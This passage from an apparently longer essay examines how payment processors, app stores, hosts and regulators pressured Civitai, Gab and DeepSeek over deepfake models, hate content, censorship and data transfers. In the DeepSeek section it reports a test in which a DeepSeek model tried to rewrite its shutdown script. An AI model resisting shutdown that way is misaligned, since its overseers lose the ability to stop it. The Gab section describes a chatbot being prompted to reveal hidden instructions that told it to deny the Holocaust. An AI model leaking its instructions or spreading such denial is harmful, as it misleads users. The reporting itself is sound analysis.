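A match also shows only that a file is the same as one Civitai deleted. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might have wanted them for satire. If Hugging Face had removed every match automatically, it would have adopted Civitai's ban, including the parts that existed only to satisfy the payment companies.

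### What Hugging Face did

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Transformer then sent Hugging Face links to the models its reporters had found, many of them from the Civitai archive. By 24 July 2025, Hugging Face had removed only some of them. One that stayed up made videos of an actress and referred to a film she had appeared in at 15. Hugging Face had also not banned the accounts that had uploaded the most, and Transformer soon found more models of the same kind on them.

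Hugging Face's response suggests that it worked through the list it had received without investigating the uploaders. This is a slow way to deal with an organised group, particularly when a few accounts had uploaded much of the material. Closing those accounts would have removed many more models than journalists could list one by one.

When journalists checked again in 2026, Hugging Face had removed some or all of the content from most of the accounts identified the year before, but the accounts themselves apparently still existed, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. It also hosted many other tools for making sexual deepfakes, including some that targeted senior US politicians and women who had become famous as teenagers.

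The European group AI Forensics then studied how people used image tools on Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where visitors run a model through a web page. It monitored popular tools and set up some of its own. Its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 73% of the requests were sexual. Of these, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and 6.7% targeted a minor. A letter to Hugging Face published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress raised the problem two days later.

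Hugging Face has less excuse for the lack of moderation on Spaces than for the archived adapters, because people run Spaces tools on its own website and can no longer use them there once it removes them.

### Why payment companies succeeded

Reporters had written about Civitai's role in sexual deepfakes since 2023, and its own users had complained. Civitai responded with rules about images but kept hosting the models. The women depicted were not its customers, so it lost little if they were dissatisfied, while models of real people attracted visitors. Civitai was still defending the "value of likeness content" on the day it banned those models.

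A payment processor can drop a site without proving that anyone made an illegal image, finding out who did it or going to court, and the site then loses its card income on a fixed date. Civitai had raised about $5 million from investors and in 2023 reportedly employed fewer than ten people, so it could hardly wait out a long dispute. The processors that might replace the old one could also set conditions before signing, and their demands, rather than those of the processor that left, led to the complete ban.

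Other suppliers had influenced Civitai before. OctoML, a company that generated images for the site, had concluded internally that some of them "could be categorized as child pornography". After 404 Media published this, the two companies introduced new safeguards (404 Media, *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*). But OctoML could control only the images that passed through its own service, while a payment processor could threaten the whole business, including the free downloads.

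Pressure from payment companies works only against a business that takes payments. Gorwa and Veale suggested in 2024 that, as hubs began to look for revenue, outsiders might use payments to put pressure on irresponsible ones. Civitai had just started selling Buzz. The archivists on Discord gave the models away, so they had no such revenue to lose. Hugging Face has paying customers, but 5,000 adapters are a tiny part of what it stores, and there are no reports of a payment processor threatening to leave over them.

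If the Enclave, the invented community with its own chatbot, charged members a monthly fee by card, a payment processor could refuse to handle the fees. The Enclave could easily get around this by collecting cash after services, or it could stop charging, since a model on members' own computers costs it almost nothing to run.

### The British block

Civitai blocked visitors from Britain from the end of 24 July 2025 rather than comply with the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* (2025) explains that the Act imposes duties on foreign services with a significant number of British users. In a notice that a user copied into *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, a discussion on a privacy forum, Civitai cited the cost of complying. It objected to biometric age checks, complicated risk assessments and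 personal liability for staff, and said it could not feasibly meet these requirements.

The block did little for the people whom the models depicted, because Civitai had banned those models everywhere two months earlier.

A few private payment companies changed what Civitai offered worldwide because it could not do without card payments. British law only led it to stop serving visitors in Britain, whom it could do without. A larger country might have had more influence, but it would still have had to persuade a small American company that complying would cost less than leaving.

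### Who should decide

Many people who dislike sexual deepfakes are still uneasy about how Civitai came to ban them. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes payment processors as "the ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily find online. These companies are unelected and need not publish their reasons or hear the people affected. In this case, the public did not learn the processor's name. The demands also went well beyond non-consensual images, to drawings of hypnosis and portraits of Harrison Ford.

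Other sites have had similar experiences. Fansly, where people sell access to mostly adult images, in effect banned furries, whose art and costumes portray animals with human features. According to 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*, the site said payment processors had classified some of this material as simulated bestiality, which most furries condemn.

Defenders of the payment processors can reply that a private company may choose its customers, and that lawful content carries no right to card payments. They can add that Civitai was no more accountable than the processors, since for more than two years it let strangers share tools for imitating women who had not been asked and had no say in the policy. The ban also need not be permanent, because Civitai wrote that it was working on ways to verify consent, which could allow models of people who had agreed.

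The reply is persuasive for sexual images of real people, where somebody is clearly wronged and the law in many places was slow to help, but it is much weaker for the models of Putin. Few card companies would want to argue with a powerful government over a satirical picture, and a government that controls its country's banks could order them to cut off a hub that dissidents use. Processors could reduce this danger by publishing their rules and explaining their decisions, but neither step would stop a government that can give them orders.

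### Whether the ban reduced abuse

No published study has measured whether the ban reduced downloads of these models or the number of abusive images. Ghosh and colleagues' bounty data ends in January 2025, almost four months before the ban. They call for a follow-up study and report that deepfakes still seemed to be present on Civitai in early 2026.

There are some signs that the ban had an early effect. One prolific maker of non-consensual images complained in the Telegram group about being "really" affected by the loss of the models. Maiberg expected the ban to disrupt such people only briefly, since the original uploaders could take their models to other sites.

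The number of deleted models probably overstates the lasting effect, because a few models account for many of the downloads. Based on figures from Hawkins and colleagues, the 100 most popular models tagged "Celebrity" made up 0.3% of the models but had 1.4 million downloads, almost 10% of the total. Archivists could meet much of the demand by saving the most popular models first, and people who already had the files did not need the archive.

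The ban may have helped less famous women more than famous ones. If only a handful of people had downloaded a model of a woman with a few thousand followers, there was a fair chance that nobody had archived it. Strangers would then no longer come across it while browsing. But an acquaintance who wanted to target her could still make a new model from 20 of her photographs, without uploading it to any hub.

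## Gab: app stores and hosting companies against a community with its own servers

Civitai gave up its models of real people because it needed card payments. The American social network Gab also lost its payment companies, as well as its app store listings, hosting company and domain registrar (the company that keeps a web address registered), but it is still running. Andrew Torba, its chief executive, and Ekrem Büyükkaya founded it in 2016 for people who objected to the speech rules of the big networks. Many of its users are on the far right, and antisemitic posts are common. Gab began as a site for people's posts and has run its own chatbots since 2024. Its dealings with app stores and hosting companies began before any open-weight chatbot existed.

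### Out of the app stores

Apple rejected Gab's app on 14 December 2016 because of pornographic content. Gab then submitted a version that blocked pornography by default. Apple rejected that version too, on 21 January 2017, for "objectionable content", including references to religion, race, gender or sexual orientation that could offend many users.

Google accepted Gab's Android app in May 2017 but removed it on 17 August, days after a deadly white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. Google said the app lacked "a sufficient level of moderation", including for content that encouraged violence or hatred against groups. Gab sued Google on competition grounds in September, dropped the suit in October and lobbied Congress instead.

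Apple and Google could only withhold Gab's app until Gab moderated its users more strictly, because they could not delete posts themselves. Torba did not want stricter moderation, and had said in 2016 that Gab would not "police what is hate speech and what isn't". He also accused Apple of double standards, since the apps of larger networks displayed the same kind of material.

Savvas Zannettou and colleagues found in 2018 that 5.4% of Gab's posts contained words from a list of hate terms, which was 2.4 times the rate on Twitter but less than half the rate on 4chan's /pol/ board. Twitter was so much larger that its app probably gave access to more hateful posts in total, so Torba had a point. But Google's complaint was about moderation, and Twitter at least had rules against such posts.

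Phone owners could still open Gab in a web browser, but Gab lost the convenience of an app and the chance that people would come across it in a store. It also gained some publicity. According to Fortune's *Uncensored social network Gab raises 1 million in crowdfunding campaign* (2017), half of a $1 million fundraising total arrived in the days after the Charlottesville rally. Google removed the app that same week, so nobody can tell how much of the money came in response to the removal.

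### A week without a host

Until October 2018, Gab's suppliers sometimes got it to remove particular posts. In September 2017 its registrar, Asia Registry, gave it 48 hours to take down a post by the founder of a neo-Nazi website, and Gab did so. In August 2018 Microsoft, which then hosted Gab on its Azure cloud service, threatened to suspend the site over two posts by a Senate candidate who had written that Jews should be raised as livestock. Torba said Gab deleted them.

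On 27 October 2018 a gunman murdered 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. He had announced on Gab that he was "going in". PayPal, the registrar GoDaddy and the publishing site Medium stopped dealing with Gab that day. PayPal said it acted against accounts that might engage in the "perpetuation of hate, violence or discriminatory intolerance". Gab's new hosting company, Joyent, told Gab it would end its service at 9 a.m. on 29 October. The storage company Backblaze and the payment company Stripe also stopped serving Gab. Stripe had suspended Gab's account earlier that month over adult content.

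Gab took its site down on the night of 28 October and expected to be offline for weeks, but it returned on 4 November. Another American registrar, Epik, had agreed to register its domain name, and Sibyl Systems, a company founded on 22 October, hosted the site.

In January 2019 Gab was paying Sibyl $1,175 a month. The invented Enclave could cover that bill if each of its five thousand members paid less than 25 cents a month, though serving a large model to all of them would cost more.

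The companies that dropped Gab also gave up their influence over it. Microsoft could get two posts removed in August because Gab needed its servers. Epik's chief executive publicly defended Gab's users, so Gab had little reason to fear a similar demand from him. A host that wants a customer to moderate more strictly may therefore achieve more by threatening to drop the customer than by doing so. But Joyent and PayPal may have wanted only to avoid helping Gab, in which case they fully succeeded.

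### How far Gab's independence goes

Gab came back in 2018 on another company's servers. It became more independent later. The notes for a 2022 episode of The Tom Woods Show, a podcast, credit Torba with building his own servers, email service and payment processor. But in January 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Gab was renting hardware in an undisclosed data centre. It still used Epik as its registrar and bought services from Cloudflare, which delivers websites and protects them from attack.

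In April 2022 Torba offered Elon Musk a seat on Gab's board and told him that Gab still lacked an internet service provider. He feared that providers would be the next companies to block Gab, and suggested that Musk's satellite network, Starlink, could solve the problem.

Replacing suppliers also takes continuing work. In 2019 Gab released Dissenter, a browser extension that let people comment on any web page, outside the site owner's control. Google and Mozilla removed it from their extension stores under their hate-speech rules. Gab responded by building its own version of the Brave browser, but has since discontinued that version.

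Although Gab had its own servers, the police could still reach it. In August 2022 prosecutors charged a Gab user with threatening to kill FBI agents, and Torba gave the FBI the man's email address, internet addresses and chat logs. Many users called this a betrayal, but Torba replied that Gab protected only lawful speech. Gab had rejected the companies' rules on hate speech, but it was still an American company with a known owner, and its servers held records of what its users did. No one else holds such records about a household that runs the Enclave's model offline.

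### Mastodon could not refuse Gab

In 2019 Gab tried to get back onto phones without the approval of Apple's and Google's app stores. It planned to switch to Mastodon, free software that lets anyone run a social network on their own server. Mastodon servers can exchange posts, and the same phone app can log in to any of them. If Gab ran on Mastodon, its users could reach it through apps that Apple and Google had already accepted. Gab promised that this would work "whether Apple and Google like it or not" in an announcement quoted in *Gab Will Become a Mastodon Fork* (2019). In a tweet on 16 May, since deleted but recorded in Free Speech Project's *Google blocks social-media app Gab from Play Store, citing hate speech*, Gab also presented the plan as a way into both stores.

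Gab switched to its own version of Mastodon on 4 July. In *Gab switches to Mastodon's code*, Mastodon's founder, Rochko (2019), condemned Gab's views but accepted that he could not stop it from using the software. He had published Mastodon under the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), which lets anyone run and change the software for any purpose as long as they keep the same licence and make their changes public.

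Mastodon's developers and users could still refuse to deal with Gab. Rochko blocked it from mastodon.social, the server he ran, and many other operators blocked it from theirs. Mastodon's official website began to list only servers that committed to opposing racism, sexism, homophobia and transphobia. These measures left Gab's own site working but cut its users off from much of the wider network.

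Tusky, Toot!, Mast and Amaroq, four of the six major phone apps listed on Mastodon's homepage, blocked Gab in some way, according to a July 2019 news report preserved by The Mail Archive. An app could block Gab by preventing people from logging in to it or by hiding posts from its servers. Gab's own app had apparently returned to Google's store by 10 July, according to the same report.

Because Tusky is also free software, other people could remove the block. In *Gab*, a programmer called johanw666 published a version of Tusky that he described as not censoring "free-speech nodes". F-Droid, a store for free Android apps, reported in *Recent events on the forum* that it would keep both apps that blocked Gab and apps that did not, provided they did not promote Gab. It would not accept an app from Gab itself.

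People argued over whether an app that blocks a server respects the freedoms that free software promises. The licence let Tusky's developers add the block and let johanw666 remove it, each without the other's permission. A block in the app affects most people, because they never change the software they install, but it can't affect someone who deliberately looks for another version.

### Why the source-code term worked

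Mastodon's licence, the AGPL, gave Rochko one power over Gab, because it requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to offer the source code to its users. In February 2021 a hacker took more than 40 million posts from Gab, along with private messages and passwords. Rochko thinks this probably happened because Gab had changed Mastodon's code and failed to adopt important security fixes.

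On 1 March, Gab took its public code offline and offered it by email instead. It then posted a password-protected archive, with the password in a separate file. The site kept changing, but Gab did not update the archive for seven months. Mastodon's lawyers sent a formal demand on 21 October 2021, and Gab updated the archive the same day.

Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, broke the same term that month. People who got into the site before its launch recognised Mastodon's software. Rochko complained that the site's terms of service described all the source code as proprietary. According to a press report quoted by Werdmuller, Truth Social's developers had apparently tried to remove signs of Mastodon and had recorded a sighting of its logo as a bug. References to Mastodon remained in the site's underlying code. Truth Social later published its source code.

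Unlike Gab, which had announced its move to Mastodon and published its code at first, Truth Social initially presented the software as its own. Both companies complied after a complaint, and neither case needed a court ruling. The term was easier to enforce than a ban on hate speech for several reasons:

- Programmers had written Mastodon's code, so copyright clearly protected it.
- The duty to publish arises when someone modifies the software, and modifying a work is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. US courts are therefore more likely to treat it as a licence condition than a rule about what people post.
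- Anyone could compare the public websites with Mastodon and check whether the companies had published up-to-date code.
- Both companies had lawyers and a business to protect, and publishing an archive cost them almost nothing. The AGPL also restores the permission of a first-time offender who fixes the breach within 30 days of a notice.

The term did not require either company to change what its users could post. If it had, Gab would have had to give up the feature that attracted its users in order to comply, and Torba would have had a reason to fight or move to other software.

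A developer could try to write a similar term for an open-weight model, requiring people to publish any derivative they offer as a service. It would be weaker than Mastodon's, because it is unclear whether copyright protects weights and because outsiders find it harder to recognise a modified model from its answers than a website from its code. It also would not cover a derivative that members run privately at home.

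### What Gab AI runs on

Gab launched a separate chatbot service, Gab AI, in January 2024. Gilbert reported in *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that the service soon offered 91 characters. When someone prompted the default chatbot, Arya, to reveal its instructions, it listed several, including one to believe that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated.

This suggests that Gab shaped at least some of the answers through written instructions that its software added to each conversation, which a model can follow without any fine-tuning. This method makes it easy to create 91 characters in a few weeks, which would be laborious if each needed its own training. It also works with closed models, but their developers can see the instructions and cut off the customer.

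In a promotional email quoted by Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, Torba called Arya "our own model". That could mean a model Gab trained from scratch, an open-weight model it fine-tuned, or somebody else's model with Gab's instructions added. Gab has not made clear which it is, and it is equally unclear where Arya runs. If Arya is derived from an open-weight model and runs on Gab's machines, the original developer can't switch it off, but if it runs through another company's service, that company can.

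In June 2026 Gab AI's page in Apple's App Store advertised access to GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. Llama and DeepSeek have published weights, so Gab could run versions of them itself, although it may pay a host to do so. Claude, Gemini and most GPT models are closed, so Gab has to send requests for them to the developers' servers or to a company authorised to provide the models.

Gab AI's phone app is too small to contain the models it advertises. Its store page lists a size of 64.8 megabytes, which could hold at most about 130 million parameters at 4 bits each, far fewer than any of those models has. The app therefore needs a connection to servers, and whoever controls those servers can stop the service.

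Suppliers' power over Gab AI differs from model to model. Anthropic could refuse to serve Claude to Gab, and Google could do the same with Gemini. Meta could try to end Gab's permission to use Llama if Gab broke the acceptable use policy. Unlike the Chinese military researchers who built ChatBIT, Gab is an American company, so Meta could sue it in the United States. DeepSeek has no use restrictions to enforce, because R1's MIT licence contains none. The app is also designed to choose a model for each request automatically, so Gab could send requests to another model if one supplier left.

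No model developer, store or host is known to have taken action against Gab AI. According to MWM, a site that collects data about apps, the app was released on Apple's App Store on 26 February 2026. MWM lists it under "Productivity" and as suitable for ages 13 and over. Blue Square Alliance described Gab AI as operating freely on X, where it could reach people who had never visited Gab and did not know who had made it.

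### Store rules and models chosen by the user

Apple has not publicly explained why it accepted Gab AI after rejecting Gab's social network. One possible reason is that the two apps look very different to a reviewer. The social app showed strangers' posts to everyone. Gab AI's description lists help with emails, documents and images, and mentions five well-known families of models but not Arya. Arya appears only in the user comments below the description, one of which recommends it to people who do not want a chatbot to lecture them.

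The app stores wrote many of their rules for apps that display users' posts. Apple's guidelines have long required such apps to filter objectionable material, accept complaints and block abusive users. These requirements suit private chatbot conversations less well, because the company itself provides the objectionable answer and only one person sees it. Apple's other ground for rejecting Gab in 2017 was content that offends people because of their religion or race, and that rule could apply unchanged to a chatbot's answers.

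Google announced in October 2023 that, from early 2024, Android apps that generate content with AI would have to let users report offensive output from inside the app. This may help when a chatbot insults a user unprompted, but it is less useful for an app like the Enclave's, whose users chose it for its opinions and are unlikely to report them.

In a report copied on downes.ca, Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks online extremism, responded to Gab's chatbots by calling for "robust content moderation in generative AI", backed by legislation. Without legislation, a company that rejects such moderation would be left to moderate its own service unless an app store or supplier stepped in.

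Stores would also find it harder to review an app that opens any model file its user chooses, since the reviewer sees the app before anyone has loaded a model. The Mastodon apps are a close precedent, because their users chose which server to connect to. About a year after Gab's switch, Google threatened to remove Mastodon-based apps for promoting hate speech, according to Techdirt. A store that treated AI apps the same way could hold the maker of a general-purpose app responsible for the Enclave's model, even though the maker had never seen it.

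The store could instead ask the app's maker to block particular models, as Tusky blocked Gab. But Tusky only had to recognise Gab's web addresses, which Gab could not keep changing without losing visitors. An app could recognise a known model by its hash, the type of code that journalists used to find Civitai's deleted files. The Enclave could get around this by fine-tuning the model slightly, which would change its hash. Banning every app that opens model files would be more effective, but would also affect people who use such apps for translation or private notes.

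Hosting companies do not have to approve a model in advance, but they can stop serving a customer that breaks their policies. Amazon stopped serving Gab's fundraising site in August 2019 because Gab had broken its policy on hateful content. A company that rents out graphics processors can put a similar policy in its contract, but it will usually have less evidence than Amazon had, because Gab's posts were public and conversations with a chatbot are not. It may need a complaint from someone who has used the chatbot, and a community can make a complaint less likely by admitting only its own members.

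### What exclusion did to Gab's audience

Gab's own figures, which suggest that exclusion barely affected its growth, mostly count registered accounts, including those whose owners no longer visit. Two outside figures give a better idea of its audience. Storyful, a social media analysis company, counted the accounts that posted during one week in January 2019, and Micah Lee of the news site *The Intercept* estimated the number of active users in March 2021.

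| Date | Registered accounts | Accounts in use |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | about 130,000, according to Torba | |
| September 2018 | about 635,000, according to Gab | |
| January 2019 | 850,000, according to Gab | 19,526 posted in a week (Storyful) |
| April 2020 | over 1.1 million, according to Gab | |
| March 2021 | about 4 million | about 100,000 active (Lee) |

Storyful's count equals 2.3% of the registered accounts, and Lee's estimate equals 2.5%. The two counts measured different things, and Storyful's leaves out people who only read. Still, they suggest that Gab had a small audience, which was larger in 2021 than in early 2019.

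The week offline seems to have done some damage. Büyükkaya resigned the day after the shooting, citing attacks from the press. In July 2020 *Slate* reported that Gab had "never quite recovered". But Gab's web traffic had almost tripled between January and July 2019, according to the analytics company SimilarWeb. The loss of users can't be measured because there is no count of active users from just before the shooting. Some people may have left because of the murders rather than the outage.

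Gab grew fastest when tech companies banned others. In January 2021 Twitter banned Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, and Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a rival network popular with conservatives. Gab claimed 2.3 million new users in a week. The Stanford Internet Observatory concluded in 2022 that these bans had been a huge boost to Gab and might have brought in millions of dollars. Before the bans, Gab's growth had stalled and its losses were rising, so they may have kept it solvent.

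No study has isolated the effect of the app stores. Truth Social, which has iPhone and Android apps, had an estimated 6.3 million monthly users in January 2025, far more than Gab's roughly 100,000 active users four years earlier. Much of the difference must come from Trump, who posts there. The comparison is consistent with the app stores having kept Gab small, but Gab's appeal was also narrow, and its users complained about how empty the site was.

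## DeepSeek: apps restricted, weights still available

The Chinese company DeepSeek had problems with the app stores in 2025 because of where it sent its users' data, whereas Gab had lost its place in the same stores because of what its users posted. DeepSeek's model R1 also had value limits, since it avoided or gave official answers to many questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which has no use clauses, so people abroad could retrain the model and use it without the app.

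### Chinese rules for public AI services

In July 2023 several Chinese ministries issued rules for generative AI. The main limit on values is in Article 4, which requires people who provide or use these services to "adhere to the core socialist values" and bars them from inciting others to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated by the law firm Sidley, 2023).

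The core socialist values are an official list of 12, including patriotism, harmony, democracy, freedom and equality. An engineer can learn little from the list about what a chatbot may say. TC260-003, a security standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, is more specific. It lists 31 risks, and the first group covers breaches of the core socialist values, such as promoting separatism or damaging the country's image. The same group includes terrorism and ethnic hatred, which many other governments also prohibit.

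The standard also requires a company to prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of a sample from the second. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and image, so to pass, a chatbot has to discuss China in an acceptable way rather than decline to discuss it.

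The rules cover services for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there, such as a factory that uses one internally. The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* reported that only organisations with a public service have to go through the security review. The ministries also dropped a fine of up to 100,000 yuan from their April draft.

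China's rules on AI services offered to the public cover DeepSeek's own chatbot because people in China use it. They don't cover a programmer in Milan who runs R1 for herself or someone who runs it offline in Shanghai, since neither offers a service to the public. Other Chinese laws still apply to anything the person in Shanghai publishes with it.

China has also used app stores to enforce its rules. In August 2023, shortly before the measures took effect, Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store and told developers they needed a Chinese licence.

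### Filters on the server and limits in the weights

A developer can limit a chatbot's answers by training the model to avoid a subject, which changes the weights, or by running separate software on its servers that checks questions and answers. People who download the weights get only the limits trained into the model.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) documents the second kind in DeepSeek's service. In February and March 2025, researchers sent R1 questions about 646 politically sensitive topics, along with 20 harmless ones for comparison. They used DeepSeek's API, which lets other programs send requests to its servers. In some cases they got the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. A local copy of R1 does not include the software that sends this message.

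ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a later test on another subject, in which the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters and in 40% without them.

However, political limits survived in R1's weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied what they called local censorship, in which one model refuses or distorts a subject that comparable models discuss normally. They contrasted it with global censorship, such as the refusal of nearly all models to help build a bomb. As far as they knew, R1 was the first model to keep local censorship when people ran it privately.

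The researchers started with 1,965 articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet and that the news site China Digital Times had archived. They used these to draw up 96 categories of sensitive subjects, collected questions on these subjects from Twitter and Reddit, and had GPT-4o write others. They discarded every question that any of three other models, two from OpenAI and one from Meta, treated as unsafe. They then put the rest to R1 and kept the ones it censored, which left about 10,030 questions in English.

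The third step matters because many questions about China are also dangerous for other reasons. Naseh and colleagues found that an OpenAI model also censored about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Using that set to measure Chinese censorship would have counted many refusals that came from ordinary safety training.

R1 usually writes out its reasoning before it answers. When it censored a question, it skipped the reasoning and gave a stock reply. Of these replies, 97.3% were positive statements about China and 2.7% were open refusals. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 stated that Taiwan has always been part of China. This pattern fits the security standard, which limits how many questions about China a model may refuse, but Naseh and colleagues did not establish why DeepSeek trained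 R1 this way. DeepSeek's earlier model V3 censored far fewer of the same questions, so the censorship probably came from choices DeepSeek made when it trained R1, not simply from Chinese text in the original training data.

A stock answer can mislead a user more than a refusal, because a refusal reveals that the model is avoiding something. Newer Chinese models may be giving stock answers more often. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes this change in models that handle images as well as text.

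Naseh and colleagues kept only questions that R1 had censored, so the 10,030 questions can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter censorship. Someone who uses R1 to write software may never notice it.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared 19 newer models on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. Ten of the models complied with requests about these claims less often than with requests about other political subjects, but by less than 10 percentage points. Models from two Chinese developers did worse, partly because of political censorship, some of which came from the provider's service rather than the model. Tests of a hosted model can therefore overstate the limits someone would find when running the weights locally.

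### Perplexity's retrained R1

The American search company Perplexity wanted to use R1 in its own products, but told users in a post quoted by eWeek that it first had to deal with the model's "bias and censorship". In February 2025, about a month after R1 came out, Perplexity published the weights of a retrained version called R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes two kinds of test. For the first, Perplexity collected more than 1,000 questions on sensitive subjects in several languages. Human annotators and other language models judged how likely a model was to evade each question or give an overly sanitised answer. On this basis, Perplexity described the retrained model as fully "uncensored". The second checked whether retraining had made the model worse at other tasks, as fine-tuning can. Perplexity found that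 the retrained model did about as well as the original on standard tests of mathematics and reasoning.

The first test is weaker evidence than the second. Perplexity chose the questions and the judges, and it was promoting a product. The test could show that the model had stopped avoiding questions, but not that its answers were "unbiased", as Perplexity claims on the model card, since a model can answer a question about Taiwan directly and still give a one-sided account. Perplexity replaced DeepSeek's choices about political answers with its own, which many readers will prefer.

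The MIT licence left DeepSeek with no legal way to stop Perplexity from releasing R1 1776, its retrained version of R1. If DeepSeek had used a licence like Baichuan 2's, which requires users to obey Chinese law, it could at least have complained to Hugging Face. Chinese regulators also had little power to act, because Perplexity retrained the model outside China and did not need to offer it to the Chinese public. A company in Beijing that used R1 1776 for a public chatbot would still have to follow the Chinese rules.

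R1 has 671 billion parameters, so it needs about 336 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A $10,000 Mac with 512 GB of memory could hold it. R1 1776 is the same size, and its Hugging Face page showed 57,030 downloads in a month and 12 sets of compressed versions. DeepSeek also published much smaller models trained on R1's answers.

Retraining can add limits as well as remove them. For example, a Chinese ministry could retrain an American model to uphold the core socialist values.

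### Italy, South Korea and Berlin

By late January 2025, DeepSeek's app topped Apple's list of free apps in the United States. Data protection authorities in several countries began asking what the company did with its users' information.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act. On 28 January it asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected, where it stored them and whether it had used personal data to train its models. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante rejected this and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

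South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission reached an agreement with the company instead. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in the country from 15 February, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including the text of prompts, which went to a ByteDance affiliate in China. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and made the app available again on 28 April.

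In Germany, the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025), Meike Kamp, objected to DeepSeek sending users' data to China. She cited Article 46(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. If the EU has not approved a country's data protection, this article allows a company to send personal data there only if the company provides suitable safeguards. Kamp did not think DeepSeek had shown that its users' data were protected in China to EU standards. She pointed out that Chinese authorities have far-reaching access to data held by Chinese companies, and that users have no enforceable rights there comparable to those in the EU.

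On 6 May 2025 the data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to provide the safeguards, stop the transfers or withdraw its apps from the German stores. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The authorities of three other German states, Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen, joined the notice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commissioner issued a notice to Apple and Google*.

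This was an unusual way to enforce privacy law. Authorities normally punish GDPR breaches with fines, according to heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores*. But DeepSeek had no branch in the EU, as The Star's *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek* (2025) noted, so Kamp would have struggled to collect one. Apple and Google, by contrast, have Irish subsidiaries that run their European stores.

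Anyone can send a notice under Article 16, and the store then decides what to do. The store can lose its protection from liability after a notice, but only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Judging whether a company's safeguards for data in China are good enough usually requires such an examination. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* stresses that the notices are not binding and warns that app stores could end up judging complicated privacy disputes, with an app "illegal" in one country and acceptable in another.

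That worry is reasonable, though a privacy authority at least gives its legal reasons in public, unlike the unnamed payment company that pressured Civitai. A binding order that DeepSeek or the stores could challenge in court would have been fairer to them and probably more effective.

Neither Apple nor Google is known to have removed the app in Germany because of the notice. As of late 2026, the Italian order is not known to have been lifted. South Korean users have been able to download the app since April 2025.

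### Why the orders did not affect local copies

None of the three authorities acted against DeepSeek because of its model's opinions. Kamp objected to the transfer of German users' data to China without safeguards. Keeping all of that data in Frankfurt would have resolved her complaint about transfers, but stopping R1 from repeating official Chinese positions on subjects such as Tiananmen would not have.

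The app sends each question to DeepSeek, which can store it. When someone runs R1 on their own computer, no data go to China, so Article 46 does not apply. The orders were also addressed to DeepSeek or the app stores, neither of which could delete copies of the model from laptops in Germany.

Privacy law still applies to some local users. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household use, but a hospital that runs R1 on its own servers still has to protect its patients' data. A company that offers R1 from servers in Europe is also responsible for its customers' data, although it does not have to send that data to China. Running the weights locally also does not resolve the Garante's question about whether DeepSeek had trained its models on personal data, because that question concerns the weights themselves.

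The orders may even have encouraged some people to run R1 locally, which protects their data from Chinese access better than any promise in DeepSeek's terms. A local copy still has the political limits that DeepSeek trained into the model, so users worried about Chinese censorship need a retrained version.

Some employers have gone further than the privacy authorities. The Star reports that NASA and the US Defense Department banned their staff from using the app, and that Texas banned it on state devices. An employer can extend such a ban to local copies of the model because it owns the computers and can inspect them, whereas a privacy authority cannot inspect the computers in every household.

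### OmeTV in Australia

The Australian regulator eSafety had more success with the app stores than Kamp did. It was concerned about OmeTV, an app that connects strangers at random for video chats, because adults could use it to find and abuse children. eSafety pointed to Apple's and Google's own duties under Australia's online safety rules, and both companies removed the app from their Australian stores.

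The legal basis probably explains much of the difference. Kamp told the stores that another company was breaking the law and left them to assess her argument, whereas eSafety could argue that the stores themselves would be in breach if they kept the app. Apple and Google also had less to examine in eSafety's case, because the danger of pairing children with unknown adults is easier to recognise than a flaw in a company's data-transfer arrangements.

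Removal from a store can also do more damage to an app like OmeTV than to a language model. OmeTV is useful only if many other people are using it at the same time, so a copy on one person's computer would be useless. R1 doesn't need other users, and if Apple and Google had removed DeepSeek's app everywhere, people could still have used the model through other companies' services or on their own machines.

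### Chinese controls on the export of models

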